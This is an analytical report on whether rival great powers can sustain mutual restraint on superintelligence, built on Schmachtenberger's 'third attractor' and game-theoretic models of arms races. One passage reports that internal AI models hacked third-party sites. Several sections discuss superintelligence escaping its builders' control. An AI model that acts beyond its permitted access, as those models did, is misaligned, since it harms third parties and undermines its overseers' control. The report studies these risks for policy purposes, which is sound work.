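# Third-attractor strategies: can rival great powers build lasting cooperation on existential technologies?

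## What a third attractor is

A third attractor is a possible future in which humanity avoids both catastrophe and oppressive control. The term comes from Daniel Schmachtenberger, who speaks and writes about threats to civilisation as a whole. He explained it in August 2022 in two long video conversations, starting with Rebel Wisdom's *In Search of the Third Attractor Part 1* (2022), and discussed it again that October on The Great Simplification, Nate Hagens's podcast on energy, the economy and the environment.

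Schmachtenberger considered dangers ranging from climate change to home-made pathogens. His reasoning also bears on a narrower problem, which is whether rival great powers that distrust each other, such as the United States and China, can jointly hold back on existential technologies for decades. An existential technology is one that could, through use, misuse or accident, destroy civilisation or permanently end human control over its future. Nuclear weapons are the familiar example, and many researchers put advanced AI in the same class.

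### Catastrophe, dystopia and a way between them

In dynamical systems theory, an attractor is a state that a system tends towards and returns to after a small disturbance. Schmachtenberger uses the word more loosely to mean the futures that present trends make most likely, and he identifies two.

One attractor is a series of worsening catastrophes. Countries race to grow their economies and armed forces without coordinating, and the damage compounds. In his account, a changing climate brings extreme weather, people flee it, states fight over resources, infrastructure and supply chains break, and the shortages start further wars. Cheaper gene synthesis may also soon let someone build a pandemic weapon in a basement.

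The other attractor is dystopia, which grows out of the attempt to prevent catastrophe. Stopping both the basement weapon-maker and the arms race takes powerful means of control because, Schmachtenberger argues, incentives alone will not hold everyone back. But an authority strong enough to check every dangerous technology could also oppress the people under it. Transparency and popular consent may keep it honest at first, but he worries that some faction will later take it over and use it for its own ends.

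A third attractor therefore has to prevent the catastrophes through a system of coordination that itself resists corruption and capture. Schmachtenberger thinks this is possible but hard. He offered no blueprint in the October conversation, but he said global governance could work as a decentralised process, without a global government.

The claim that strong control leads to dystopia is the weaker half of the argument. It rests on a broad reading of history, in which people with great power have mostly abused it. But some states hold a monopoly of force at home without becoming tyrannies, so it seems safer to treat dystopia as a constant risk of strong controls than as their inevitable result.

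Even so, the two conditions are in tension. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a paper on how AI could lead to the killing of most or all humans, treats it as a tautology that to prevent such an event, the power to prevent it must exist somewhere, whether concentrated or distributed. If that is right, every version of the third attractor needs that power. The dispute is over who should hold it and who can check the holder, a political question the paper leaves open.

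### The multipolar trap

Schmachtenberger traces the catastrophes to a pattern he calls the multipolar trap. Several actors compete, and some action gives whoever takes it a short-term advantage. The others must then take it too or lose, even though they all end up worse off once everyone does.

His plainest example is a forest between two tribes. If one tribe leaves the trees standing, the other cuts them down anyway, so the forest is still lost and its rival has more wealth for the next war. The first tribe therefore cuts too, and it takes more timber than it needs because any tree it leaves may go to the enemy. As a result, both tribes cut faster than either would alone. This can happen even if neither is greedy and both would rather keep the forest.

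Inside a state, this trap has a known remedy. The government declares the forest a national park and arrests anyone who logs there, so a company that leaves the trees alone no longer loses them to a competitor. Hagens objected that governments often fail to do this, and pointed to Brazil, which clears its own rainforest to grow soybeans. Schmachtenberger replied that Brazil is caught in the same trap in its competition with other countries, since a country whose economy grows more slowly than others' loses standing among them. He claimed only that law backed by a monopoly of force can break a trap, not that a government is guaranteed to use it that way.

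No one has a monopoly of force over the great powers. Punishing a country that has nuclear weapons, or that makes goods everyone else needs, can easily do more harm in the short run than the behaviour it would stop. Schmachtenberger concluded that the major powers would have to accept limits voluntarily, each knowing that the others accept them too. He guessed that an agreement between the United States and China alone would be enough to get the rest of the world to follow, but said that getting both to agree would be hard.

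The trap is as old as tribal warfare, but in an earlier interview, The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 7*, Schmachtenberger argued that it now threatens everyone, mainly because of technology. Lions and gazelles also compete, but slightly faster lions catch the slower gazelles and leave the faster ones to breed, so the two species stay roughly matched. Humans invent tools far more quickly than their surroundings can adapt. Rivals copy and improve on each invention, so competition keeps giving both sides more power. On a finite planet, he argued, this must eventually destroy the system in which they compete.

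This account does not fit every arms build-up. The Atlantic Council's *Arms Racing Under Nuclear Tripolarity* (2022) found that since the Cold War the United States, Russia and China have developed their nuclear weapons largely for reasons other than each other's build-ups, with shorter-range "theater" weapons as a possible limited exception. If a state is arming for other reasons, its rival's restraint will do little to stop it. Anyone who proposes mutual restraint on a technology therefore has to show that the rivals are developing it in response to each other.

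### From the future of civilisation to two rivals

Most people who have taken up the term use it broadly. What Is Emerging's *Co-Creating the Third Attractor* (2025), an announcement for a gathering in India, credits the term to Schmachtenberger and lists it among other visions of a transformed world, such as "Regenerative Civilization" and "Game B". Tristan Harris (2025) applied the scheme to AI in his TED talk *The Narrow Path*. He expects chaos if everyone gets powerful AI without matching responsibility, and dystopia if a few companies or governments control it. He wants a narrow path between the two, on which responsibility matches power at every level. According to The Singju Post's transcript of the talk, he called chaos an "endgame attractor". But he mainly discusses how a society should distribute AI, and only partly how two hostile states should deal with each other.

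For rivals, a narrower sense of the term is more useful. The two outcomes to avoid are an arms race and unilateral restraint, in which one side slows or stops while its rival continues. The third attractor is then lasting mutual restraint, in which each side slows or stops on condition that the other does, and the arrangement creates no unaccountable power. No author appears to have defined the term against exactly this pair, so the narrower sense is this report's adaptation of Schmachtenberger's idea.

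An essay in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, comes closest to the idea without using the term. It describes two runners at a starting line, with a great prize for the winner and a punishment for the loser. If winning and losing are the only possibilities, each should run as hard as possible. But they could also agree to cancel the race and keep things as they are. The essay calls this the obvious best choice when the United States and China are about level in AI, since each must then take the chance of losing seriously. The analogy makes cancelling look easier than it is, because it treats cancellation as a joint choice. Real governments choose separately, and either could agree to cancel and then race anyway.

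Narrowing the idea this way also leaves out the causes that Schmachtenberger thinks all the dangers share. He told Rutt that dealing with one danger at a time, such as a particular AI scenario, gains little time because those causes will soon produce another. In the conversation with Hagens, he sorted remedies into three kinds: triage to stave off an immediate disaster, transitional changes to existing institutions, and a long-term redesign of governance from scratch. A treaty between two states on one technology would presumably count as triage, or at most as a transitional step. He did not dismiss such work, because triage provides the time needed for any deeper change.

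Two rivals developing an existential technology can end up in four quite different situations:

- Both race, each because the other does.
- One side stops and its rival continues. This is unlikely to last, and leaders seldom dare to try it: the Carnegie Endowment (2025) writes that the leaders of nuclear-armed states feel unilateral disarmament would destroy them politically.
- One power dominates. It has won the race, or its rival has given up, and it now forbids the technology to everyone else. Some American strategists favour a version of this for AI, in which democracies build superintelligence first (AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) and use the lead against authoritarian states.
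- The rivals restrain themselves jointly, and neither is in a position to dictate to the other.

People often group the last two together as "control", which hides the main point of disagreement. A dominant power might well prevent catastrophe, but because nobody outside could check it, it would also be Schmachtenberger's dystopia on an international scale, or could become that under one bad government. Joint restraint at least leaves two parties who can watch each other. It could still fail the condition on capture, since two governments could share a monopoly and abuse it together.

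### Equilibrium and attractor

An agreement that nobody wants to break today can still fall apart at the first shock. In game theory, an equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. An agreement can meet that definition without being an attractor, which, as above, is a state the system returns to after a disturbance.

A ball on uneven ground shows the difference between an equilibrium and an attractor. The ball can rest at the bottom of a basin or balanced on top of a ridge, so both spots are equilibria. Only the bottom of the basin is an attractor, because a ball nudged there rolls back, while a ball nudged off the ridge rolls down one side and does not return. The width of the basin determines how hard a push the ball can take and still roll back. For an arms agreement, the push might be a real violation, a change of government, or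 a faulty report that the other side has cheated.

Whether joint restraint lies in a basin, on a ridge or on an open slope depends on what each side stands to get. Four letters cover the possibilities, and the table ranks them from 4 (best) to 1 (worst) in the two games that matter most here. (Many textbooks use R for the reward from cooperating. Below, it stands for the race.)

| Payoff | The side itself | Its rival | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
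|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | restrains | restrains | 3 | 4 |
| T | advances | restrains | 4 | 3 |
| R | advances | advances | 2 | 2 |
| S | restrains | advances | 1 | 1 |

The two tribes in the forest are playing a prisoner's dilemma. If the other tribe spares the trees, cutting them brings a lead in the next war (T exceeds C). If the other tribe cuts, sparing the trees means losing both the forest and the war (R exceeds S). Cutting is better in either case, so the race is the only equilibrium of a single round, even though both tribes prefer C to R. In the picture of the ball, joint restraint lies on a slope, so an agreement can place the ball there but nothing keeps it there.

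The assurance game differs only in that C exceeds T, so each side would rather restrain together with its rival than advance alone. Each side still prefers racing to being the only one to stop. The game therefore has two equilibria, joint restraint and the race, and which one the rivals reach depends on what they expect of each other.

A little algebra locates the ridge between them. Suppose one side thinks its rival will restrain with probability *p*. Restraining then brings it *p*C + (1 − *p*)S on average, and advancing brings it *p*T + (1 − *p*)R. Restraint is the better choice when

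*p* > (R − S) / [(C − T) + (R − S)].

If the ranks in the table stand for actual amounts, the threshold is one half. At exactly that level of confidence, neither side gains by switching, so the two are in an unstable equilibrium, like a ball on a ridge. If both are slightly more confident, they restrain, see each other do so, and grow more confident still, but if both are slightly less confident, they slide into the race. Lowering S from 1 to −7 makes being left behind far worse and raises the threshold to nine tenths. Joint restraint is still an equilibrium, but its basin now includes only cases where each side is almost certain the other will restrain, so one convincing rumour could push them out of it.

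### Which game the rivals are playing

Much of the argument over AI depends on whether T exceeds C, though writers do not often put it that way. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* holds that states will race even if catastrophe is likely, because certain defeat and the loss of sovereignty look worse to them. This amounts to claiming that R exceeds S, which may well be correct. But R exceeds S in both games, so the claim does not show that cooperation is hopeless.

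Danger to the winner could turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. If racing is dangerous only because both sides are hurrying, R falls, but a side that could advance alone without hurrying would still want to, so the prisoner's dilemma remains. If the technology is likely to escape the control of whoever builds it first, T falls too, perhaps below C. Harris said that once everyone knows that everyone knows the present path is insane, the rational choice is to coordinate. His argument is good in an assurance game, where such shared knowledge raises *p*, but in a prisoner's dilemma both sides could share that knowledge fully and still advance.

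Given the same facts, governments may also rank the outcomes differently. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* observes that the United States and China share an interest in human survival but that their interests differ on relative gains and the distribution of power. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* notes that a race can leave both sides worse off in absolute terms even if one gains power over the other. A government that cares about how its own people fare might therefore rank C above T, while one that cares about its lead over its rival ranks T above C. An outsider would have trouble telling the two governments apart.

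Public statements do little to show which of the two games rivals are playing. The Center for American Progress recounts that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that internal models had hacked third-party sites. Anthropic then said that the world would benefit from a verifiable mechanism for "coordinated pacing", and OpenAI's chief scientist also wrote in favour of coordinating to slow down. A government could say the same. Such a statement shows that the speaker prefers C to R, but players in both games have that preference. Even in a prisoner's dilemma, a player has good reason to call for joint restraint, whether or not it intends to comply.

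Since nobody can be sure which game is in play, an arrangement that works only among rivals who already prefer restraint would be a poor thing to rely on. The machinery of an agreement (inspections, penalties, shared benefits) has to change the payoffs or the expectations, and it faces three questions:

1. Can mutual restraint be an equilibrium, so that neither side gains by secretly or suddenly advancing on its own?
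2. Can rivals reach it from a race that is already under way, when each fears being the only one to slow down?
3. After a breach or a false alarm, do the parties return to restraint, or does the race begin again?

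## What happens when both sides race or one stops alone

### The case for racing

Most people who want their country to race towards superintelligence admit that racing is dangerous. They think that losing would be worse. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave an early and unusually complete version of this argument in June 2024, in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his long essay *Situational Awareness*. It rests on four premises:

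1. Superintelligence will give whoever has it a decisive military advantage.
2. China will not stay out of the race.
3. An agreement to stop would fail, because breakout (a secret or sudden advance to gain a lead) is too easy and too tempting.
4. A democratic leader with a comfortable lead can spend part of it on safety.

The conclusion has since become a political slogan. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote President Trump from a September 2026 news report: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But some who defend speed now mean a race for markets and influence. The consultancy American Global Strategies (2026) calls the race "America's to lose" and expects the winner to be the power that innovates and spreads its AI around the world fastest. The argument for this kind of race doesn't assume that the winner gains a decisive military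 advantage, but it also gives a country much less reason to risk catastrophe. The case for racing to superintelligence therefore still depends on Aschenbrenner's premises.

### Would the advantage be decisive?

Aschenbrenner's main comparison is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but a coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. He expects billions of automated researchers to squeeze decades of military progress into a few years, so that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be worth as much as the coalition's lead over Iraq. Such a lead might even defeat nuclear deterrence, because better sensors could find submarines and tiny drones could sabotage missiles. He thinks a lead of months might be enough if AI begins to improve itself very quickly.

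James Fearon, a political scientist whom Rendall and colleagues cite, doubts that superintelligence would undermine nuclear deterrence. He argues that nuclear powers could adopt countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome, though nobody can yet test either his claim or the one he disputes.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) also question whether arriving first would bring military dominance, which may depend instead on how far apart the rivals are. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that at least matches the most competent humans in every cognitive field.) For example, a state whose AI is at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. A gap that wide is hard to open because the follower can steal or imitate the leader's models, or sabotage its data centres. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China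 AI Race* puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at two to three months, down from an earlier estimate of 12 to 14 months. This is evidence about ordinary progress and does not rule out a much wider gap if AI starts to speed up its own development.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, grant the premise and turn it against the conclusion. If superintelligence really is decisive, a nuclear-armed rival has good reason to attack the project before it succeeds, perhaps with cyberattacks or limited strikes on data centres. They see three ways for the United States to avoid this:

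- China does not realise what superintelligence would mean. But then it is not racing, and the United States has no race to win.
- The United States hides its progress. This is unlikely to work, because construction, power use and supply chains would give the project away.
- China believes it can win. The race is then so close that nobody has time to spare for safety.

Espionage makes the problem worse because China keeps pace if it can steal from the project, and security that prevents the theft gives it more reason to attack.

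This argument seems sound, but it may overstate how readily a state would use force. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. They add that leaders who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction are unlikely to fight over it. They think an attack would become more likely if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

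### Will the rival keep going?

In 2024 Aschenbrenner predicted that China would start racing once its leaders understood the stakes, and that it could compete by building more than the United States and stealing American algorithms. China could already make chips he considered good enough, and in the previous decade it had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total.

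The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) describes American and Chinese aims for the world order as "fundamentally at odds", which is a political reason to expect a contest. That may be so, but American and Soviet aims were also at odds, and the two states still signed arms agreements.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in July 2025 that no race to AGI was under way. Governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and companies were releasing many leading models openly. In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues still judged that China did not appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, an American sprint meant to beat China could cause China to start racing.

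Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say what a state should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless, because they consider such certainty unrealistic. This leaves a gap, since a cautious defence ministry will plan for that case. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, leading to either loss of control or Chinese dominance, which it considers equally bad. A government that puts its own survival first will then build. Changing its decision would require lowering the 20%, and American restraint alone may not do that.

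### Would an agreement break?

Aschenbrenner thinks that arms control worked in the 1980s because it left both superpowers with thousands of warheads, so either side would have gained little by secretly building more. A ban on superintelligence would be closer to complete nuclear disarmament, in which the first state to rearm could overwhelm everyone else. He argues that if a few months' lead decides everything, the temptation to cheat is too strong for any agreement to last.

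Katzke and Futerman reply that a superintelligence project would need huge data centres, which satellites can detect. They concede that this could change if developers learn to spread training across many sites or come to need much less computing power. They also argue that a state has no motive to cheat if it prefers joint restraint, which makes the situation an assurance game, or what they call a "trust dilemma".

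That second reply depends heavily on its payoffs, which are 10 for joint restraint, 2 for advancing alone, 1 for a race and 0 for restraining alone. By the threshold formula above, a state with those payoffs should restrain if it sees more than an 11% chance that its rival will. The threshold is so low partly because the payoffs make restraining alone barely worse than racing, an assumption Aschenbrenner would reject.

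Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin instead with a prisoner's dilemma. They lower the payoff from a race because races are dangerous, and the payoff from advancing alone because the advantage may not be decisive. Advancing alone then has the same payoff as joint restraint, and they conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But racing still does as well as restraint against a rival that restrains itself, and better against one that races, so a state with any doubt about its rival does better on average by racing. They warn against putting much weight on the exact numbers, and rely on deterrence and cooperation to make a rival less likely to race.

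### Can the leader stay safe?

Aschenbrenner wants a lead of about two years, so that the leader could pause for six months at a critical moment, or move much of its computing power to safety research, and still finish first. Once its victory was certain, the leader would offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere. He says a lead of only two months would leave no margin for safety. By that standard, a gap of two to three months between American and Chinese models leaves almost none.

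Speed also works against him, as Katzke and Futerman point out. An advantage is most likely to be decisive if AI improves too fast for anyone to catch up, and that is also when developers have the least time to learn to control it. Even a perfectly controlled superintelligence would give the company, official or agency in charge of it enormous power over the rest of the country and make a coup much easier. The winner of the race could therefore end up in Schmachtenberger's dystopia even if no foreign enemy interfered.

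Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that much safety research consists of tests for dangerous behaviour, which are of little use to a developer under too much competitive pressure to stop after a bad result. If racing doubles the pace of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models. There is a fair argument that speed helps safety research, because stronger models make better subjects and can do some of the research themselves, but new laws and international agreements take time however good the models are.

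### How competition erodes safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this pressure. In it, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *µ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, wins. Its AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

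A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A large *µ* means skill matters more than cutting corners.

Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *es*. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases a disaster is now more likely by *ε*. The gain and the loss balance when

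*s* = *µ*/(*en*),

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. More teams and more enmity therefore make everyone less careful.

The formulas for all three states of knowledge give these risks of disaster with two teams:

| What each team knows | *e* = 1, *µ* = 2 | *e* = 0.5, *µ* = 2 | *e* = 0.5, *µ* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No one's capability | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own | 33% | 19% | 78% |
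| Everyone's | 42% | 23% | 67% |

Knowledge raises the risk because teams can use it to decide when to gamble. A team that knows it is weak can win only by cutting corners. When every team knows every capability, the strongest team takes only as much precaution as its lead allows (its lead divided by *e*), which is almost none if the runner-up is close behind. In this model, ignorance is never more dangerous than knowledge. But full knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and cutting corners matters more than skill, as in the last column.

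The teams in the model learn how capable their rivals are but have no agreement to verify, so the result is not an argument against inspections. However, inspectors who found out how close a rival was could make a later race more reckless if the agreement collapsed.

The model also does not support the Lowy Institute essay's bleaker claim that it is rational to ignore the risk of extinction because everyone shares it while only the winner gets the prize. Sharing a risk does not make it smaller for the state that takes it. Even at *e* = 1, the teams in the model give up some chance of winning for safety, unless skill counts for nothing or the top two teams are exactly level.

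### How long a halted leader stays ahead

Most people who discuss a pause want a mutual one, not for one country to stop alone, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. Still, how much time a country has after stopping alone matters a lot, because it determines how long the country can wait for its rival to join.

Li Gan, an economist, works this out in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026). Suppose the leader halts with a capability gap of *G*₀. The follower's own research closes a fixed amount *a* of the gap each month. Diffusion, meaning knowledge that reaches the follower from the leader, closes a fixed share *d* of whatever gap remains. After *t* months the gap is

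*G*(*t*) = (*G*₀ + *a*/*d*)e^(−*dt*) − *a*/*d*.

Setting this to zero gives the time the follower needs to catch up:

*T* = ln(1 + *u*)/*d*, where *u* = *dG*₀/*a*.

Here *u* is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research at the moment of the halt. If the follower had been keeping pace until then, it was *G*₀/(*a* + *dG*₀) months behind. Dividing the catch-up time by that lead gives

(1 + *u*)ln(1 + *u*)/*u*,

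which is always greater than 1 when there is any diffusion. The leader stays ahead for longer than its lead suggests because the follower has less and less to copy as it draws near.

With *u* at about 3.9, the ratio is 2, so a six-month lead lasts about twelve months. At first the follower gets nearly four times as much from the leader as from its own work, but by the end it relies almost entirely on its own research.

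The twelve months are an assumption, however. Gan took them and a lead of four to eight months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and calculated *u* from the two. With the same twelve months, *u* would be 15.8 for a four-month lead and 1.4 for an eight-month lead. Nobody has measured *u*. If diffusion and the follower's own research contributed equally, a six-month lead would last only a little over eight months. The follower would also catch up sooner if its own research sped up.

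A leader that slows down instead of stopping can stay ahead if it keeps moving fast enough. If it advances at a steady speed *v*, the gap moves towards (*v* − *a*)/*d*, where *a* is the speed of the follower's own research. The follower never overtakes if *v* is at least *a*. If *v* is lower, the follower eventually overtakes unless the leader reaches the finish first. In Gan's fuller simulation, where research speeds up on both sides, the leader can stay ahead with less than 1% of its computing power on capability research, compared with 50% at full speed. But slowing down can shrink the gap even when the leader stays in front, which leaves it less time to spare if it later needs to stop.

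In the simulation, pausing alone lowers the risk of catastrophe almost as much as a joint pause. The risk is 80% if both countries race, 29% if only the leader pauses for twelve months, and 27% if both do. These figures assume that the danger from both countries ends as soon as one of them builds AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. That is a very strong assumption, and without it, even a joint pause of 24 months leaves the risk at 79% rather than 7%.

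A country's own safety rules can backfire. Gan tested a monthly limit on risk and a rule that made companies use older models for their research. Both made a catastrophe in the leading country less likely but raised the risk for the world, because they slowed the leader late in the process, when the follower could catch up with highly capable AI of its own.

### The hydrogen bomb decision, 1949 to 1952

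The United States once considered stopping alone on a weapon it expected the Soviet Union to want. After the Soviets tested their first atomic bomb in August 1949, several American officials and physicists called for a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times more powerful. In October the General Advisory Committee, a group of scientists led by Robert Oppenheimer that advised the Atomic Energy Commission, unanimously opposed the programme.

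Six of the eight members present wanted the United States to commit unconditionally to not developing the weapon. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted the commitment to depend on the Soviet response and proposed that the president invite other nations to join a pledge. They thought this could work even without inspectors, since the United States would probably detect another country's test and already had enough atomic bombs to retaliate.

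President Truman did not make the offer. In January 1950, after his advisers told him that the Soviets could build the bomb too, he announced that work would go ahead. Oppenheimer and others tried again in 1952, as Barton Bernstein recounts in *Crossing the Rubicon* (1989). A State Department panel proposed postponing the first full test and seeking an agreement that neither side would conduct one. The government refused, and in November 1952 the United States set off a device of about ten megatons.

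Soviet restraint looks unlikely in hindsight. Soviet physicists were studying hydrogen bombs by 1946, and by 1948 Andrei Sakharov was working on a design, well before Truman's announcement. Sakharov wrote in his memoirs that Soviet leaders would have seen an American halt as a trick or a sign of weakness, and would have carried on either way. He was a scientist, not one of those leaders, so his informed opinion can't prove what they would have done.

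Even so, the United States might have been able to wait safely. Herbert York, a physicist who directed an American weapons laboratory, argued in *The Advisors* (1976) that the United States could have held back until the Soviets tested and still responded in time. The first Soviet thermonuclear test, in August 1953, yielded about 400 kilotons, less than the largest American fission bomb of the time. The Soviets did not test a two-stage hydrogen bomb, the kind that can reach many megatons, until November 1955.

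In the payoff table's terms, York argued that S was not much worse than R, because the United States already had a large stockpile of atomic bombs and could start late. A country that stopped work on superintelligence might not have comparable protection. If Aschenbrenner's first premise is right and a lead of months can disarm a nuclear power, that country's existing weapons would offer little protection while it waited.

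### A company's pledge to pause

Companies can also find it hard to stop alone. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that pledge in February 2026, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. The new condition resembles Aschenbrenner's position that only a leader with time to spare can be careful.

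This evidence is about firms and should not be applied to states. A company that pauses can lose customers, staff and investors to a competitor within months, and it cannot make the competitor pause too. A government can make the companies on its own territory pause, though not a foreign rival.

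## When mutual restraint is an equilibrium

In a prisoner's dilemma, a government never gains by holding back its own companies, whatever its rival does. Joint restraint can still be an equilibrium if the danger is so great that neither side wants to advance alone, or if the two sides expect to deal with each other for long enough that the threat of retaliation deters cheating.

### How shared danger changes the game

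Katzke and Futerman assume payoffs that give neither side a reason to cheat. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the American policy institute RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) instead derive the payoffs from a few quantities, so a reader can see at which values the game changes.

In their model, two countries each choose a baseline pace of development or an accelerated one that neglects safety. One of them will build AGI first and receive a benefit *A*, while the other receives a smaller benefit *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance drops to *x*, which is less than half. Acceleration by either country also costs both of them *h*, the expected harm from a catastrophe. The payoffs are

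C = (*A* + *B*)/2

T = (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *h*

R = (*A* + *B*)/2 − *h*

S = *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *h*.

Only joint restraint avoids the harm, so *h* lowers every payoff except C. Accelerating alone beats joint restraint when

(½ − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *h*.

The left side is what a country gains by improving its odds of coming first. Abraham and colleagues don't put numbers on any of this, so suppose that *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is a quarter. The left side is then 2, and the game changes when the expected harm passes 2:

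| Payoff | The side itself | Its rival | *h* = 1 | *h* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | restrains | restrains | 6 | 6 |
| T | accelerates | restrains | 7 | 5 |
| R | accelerates | accelerates | 5 | 3 |
| S | restrains | accelerates | 3 | 1 |

The game is a prisoner's dilemma when *h* is 1. Raising *h* to 3 brings T below C, which makes it an assurance game in which joint restraint is an equilibrium.

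In this model, mutual racing also remains an equilibrium however great the danger. R exceeds S by 2 whatever *h* is, because a country with an accelerating rival faces the harm whether or not it accelerates too. By the formula for *p* in the first section, a country should restrain itself if it thinks the chance of its rival doing the same is above 2/*h*, which is two thirds when *h* is 3 and one fifth when *h* is 10. Greater danger therefore widens the basin around restraint but does not eliminate the basin around racing. This might change if a second racer made a catastrophe more likely, because enough added danger would push R below S. Abraham and colleagues leave that possibility to later work.

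Restraint in the RAND model is really a slower and safer race, with a winner at the end. An essay on an online forum, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, considers a complete halt, after which nobody has superintelligence and nobody has gained or lost anything. A country that builds it alone either wins or loses control of its AI, which is a catastrophe for everyone. If the catastrophe is *m* times as bad as victory is good, building alone becomes worse than a joint halt once the chance of catastrophe exceeds

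1/(1 + *m*).

In the essay's formula, the chance of doom needed for deterrence depends on *m*, the ratio of how bad catastrophe is to how good victory is. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good, a 10% chance is enough. The threshold is 50% only if *m* is 1. The essay is a response to people like Hunter Ash, a critic of the AI safety movement, who wrote that deterrence cannot work unless the chance of doom is well above 50%. One reader replied that *m* may be lower for an individual leader than for a country, because superintelligence could save that leader from ageing and death.

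The formula leaves out how bad it would be to lose the race, because nobody loses if everybody halts. But the worse losing would be, the more a country must trust its rival to halt. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% and *m* is 9. If losing is as bad as winning is good, a country should halt once it is more than 44% confident that its rival will. If losing is five times as bad, it must be more than 71% confident. The fear of Chinese or American domination is therefore a good reason to demand strong assurances.

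### Making cheating costly later

Rivals in a prisoner's dilemma may still restrain themselves if they have to play it over and over. Suppose each side keeps an agreement as long as the other does, and after one breach races for ever. Game theorists call this strategy a grim trigger. Let *δ*, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that a government gives to the next round relative to the present one. Keeping the agreement brings C in every round. Cheating brings T once and R from then on, which averages out, with the weights applied, at (1 − *δ*)T + *δ*R. Restraint is at least as good as cheating if

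*δ* ≥ (T − C)/(T − R).

With T = 5, C = 3 and R = 1, the right side is 2/4, or 0.5, so a government that gives the next round at least half as much weight as this one has no reason to cheat.

A round lasts as long as the rival takes to notice a breach and respond. With these payoffs, a government that discounts the future by 10% a year would still comply if it expected a response within six years. Impatience may therefore be a minor obstacle, although a leader who expects to leave office in two years may discount the future more steeply.

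The more serious objection is that a breakout could end the game before rivals can punish it. A country can build nuclear weapons without using them, but Ash argues that building a superintelligence and using it are the same act, so a rival that starts building one in response is already too late.

The formula can take this into account. Suppose a breakout has a chance *b* of settling the contest for good, so that the cheat goes on receiving T for ever. The condition becomes

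*δ* ≥ (T − C)/[(1 − *b*)(T − R)].

With the same payoffs, a 20% chance of a decisive breakout raises the required weight on the future from 0.5 to 0.625. At 50% or more, no government that discounts the future at all would comply. Aschenbrenner's case against an agreement is therefore sound if a lead of a few months is decisive, as he claims, and T still exceeds C. If the technology is dangerous enough to push T below C, a decisive breakout is worth less than mutual restraint, and the agreement can survive without any threat of punishment.

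Abraham and colleagues also model a repeated race in which the arrival of AGI ends the game. If countries earn the same from ordinary AI in the meantime whatever pace they choose, their condition for a grim trigger to work reduces to

*h* > *a*(½ − *x*)(*A* − *B*),

where *a* is the chance that AGI arrives in any one round. Apart from *a*, this is the condition for the single game. In the example with *h* at 1, the only equilibrium of a single game was a race, but restraint can now last if *a* is below one half. A cheat gets a head start for just one round before the rival accelerates too, whereas the danger it has created remains until AGI arrives.

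Abraham and colleagues treat *a* as constant, though they note that it may rise as knowledge accumulates. If it does, an agreement could be stable for years and then break down near the end of development, when both sides need it most. Higher profits from careful development along the way would help sustain the agreement, but they too matter less as the end approaches.

Repetition may not help at all. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, another RAND paper, Root (2026) starts from a game in which the United States and China sabotage each other even though cooperation would bring both more economic growth. Adding repeated play made the rivalry worse, as did adding "wonder weapons" and pre-emptive strikes. Conditions that could support cooperation appeared only when Root included existential risks that build up over time. The result does not contradict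 the grim trigger formula, because Root's rivals start out sabotaging each other, not just competing in research. It suggests that shared danger supports an agreement better than repetition alone.

### Four strategic worlds

These models treat the rivals as equals. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint from May that has not been through peer review, let one state be ahead. Each state chooses once, either to race towards superintelligence or to pause, and four variables determine what it should do:

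- the capability gap between the leader and the follower;
- the winner's advantage, from 0 (the loser does as well as the winner) to 1 (the winner takes everything);
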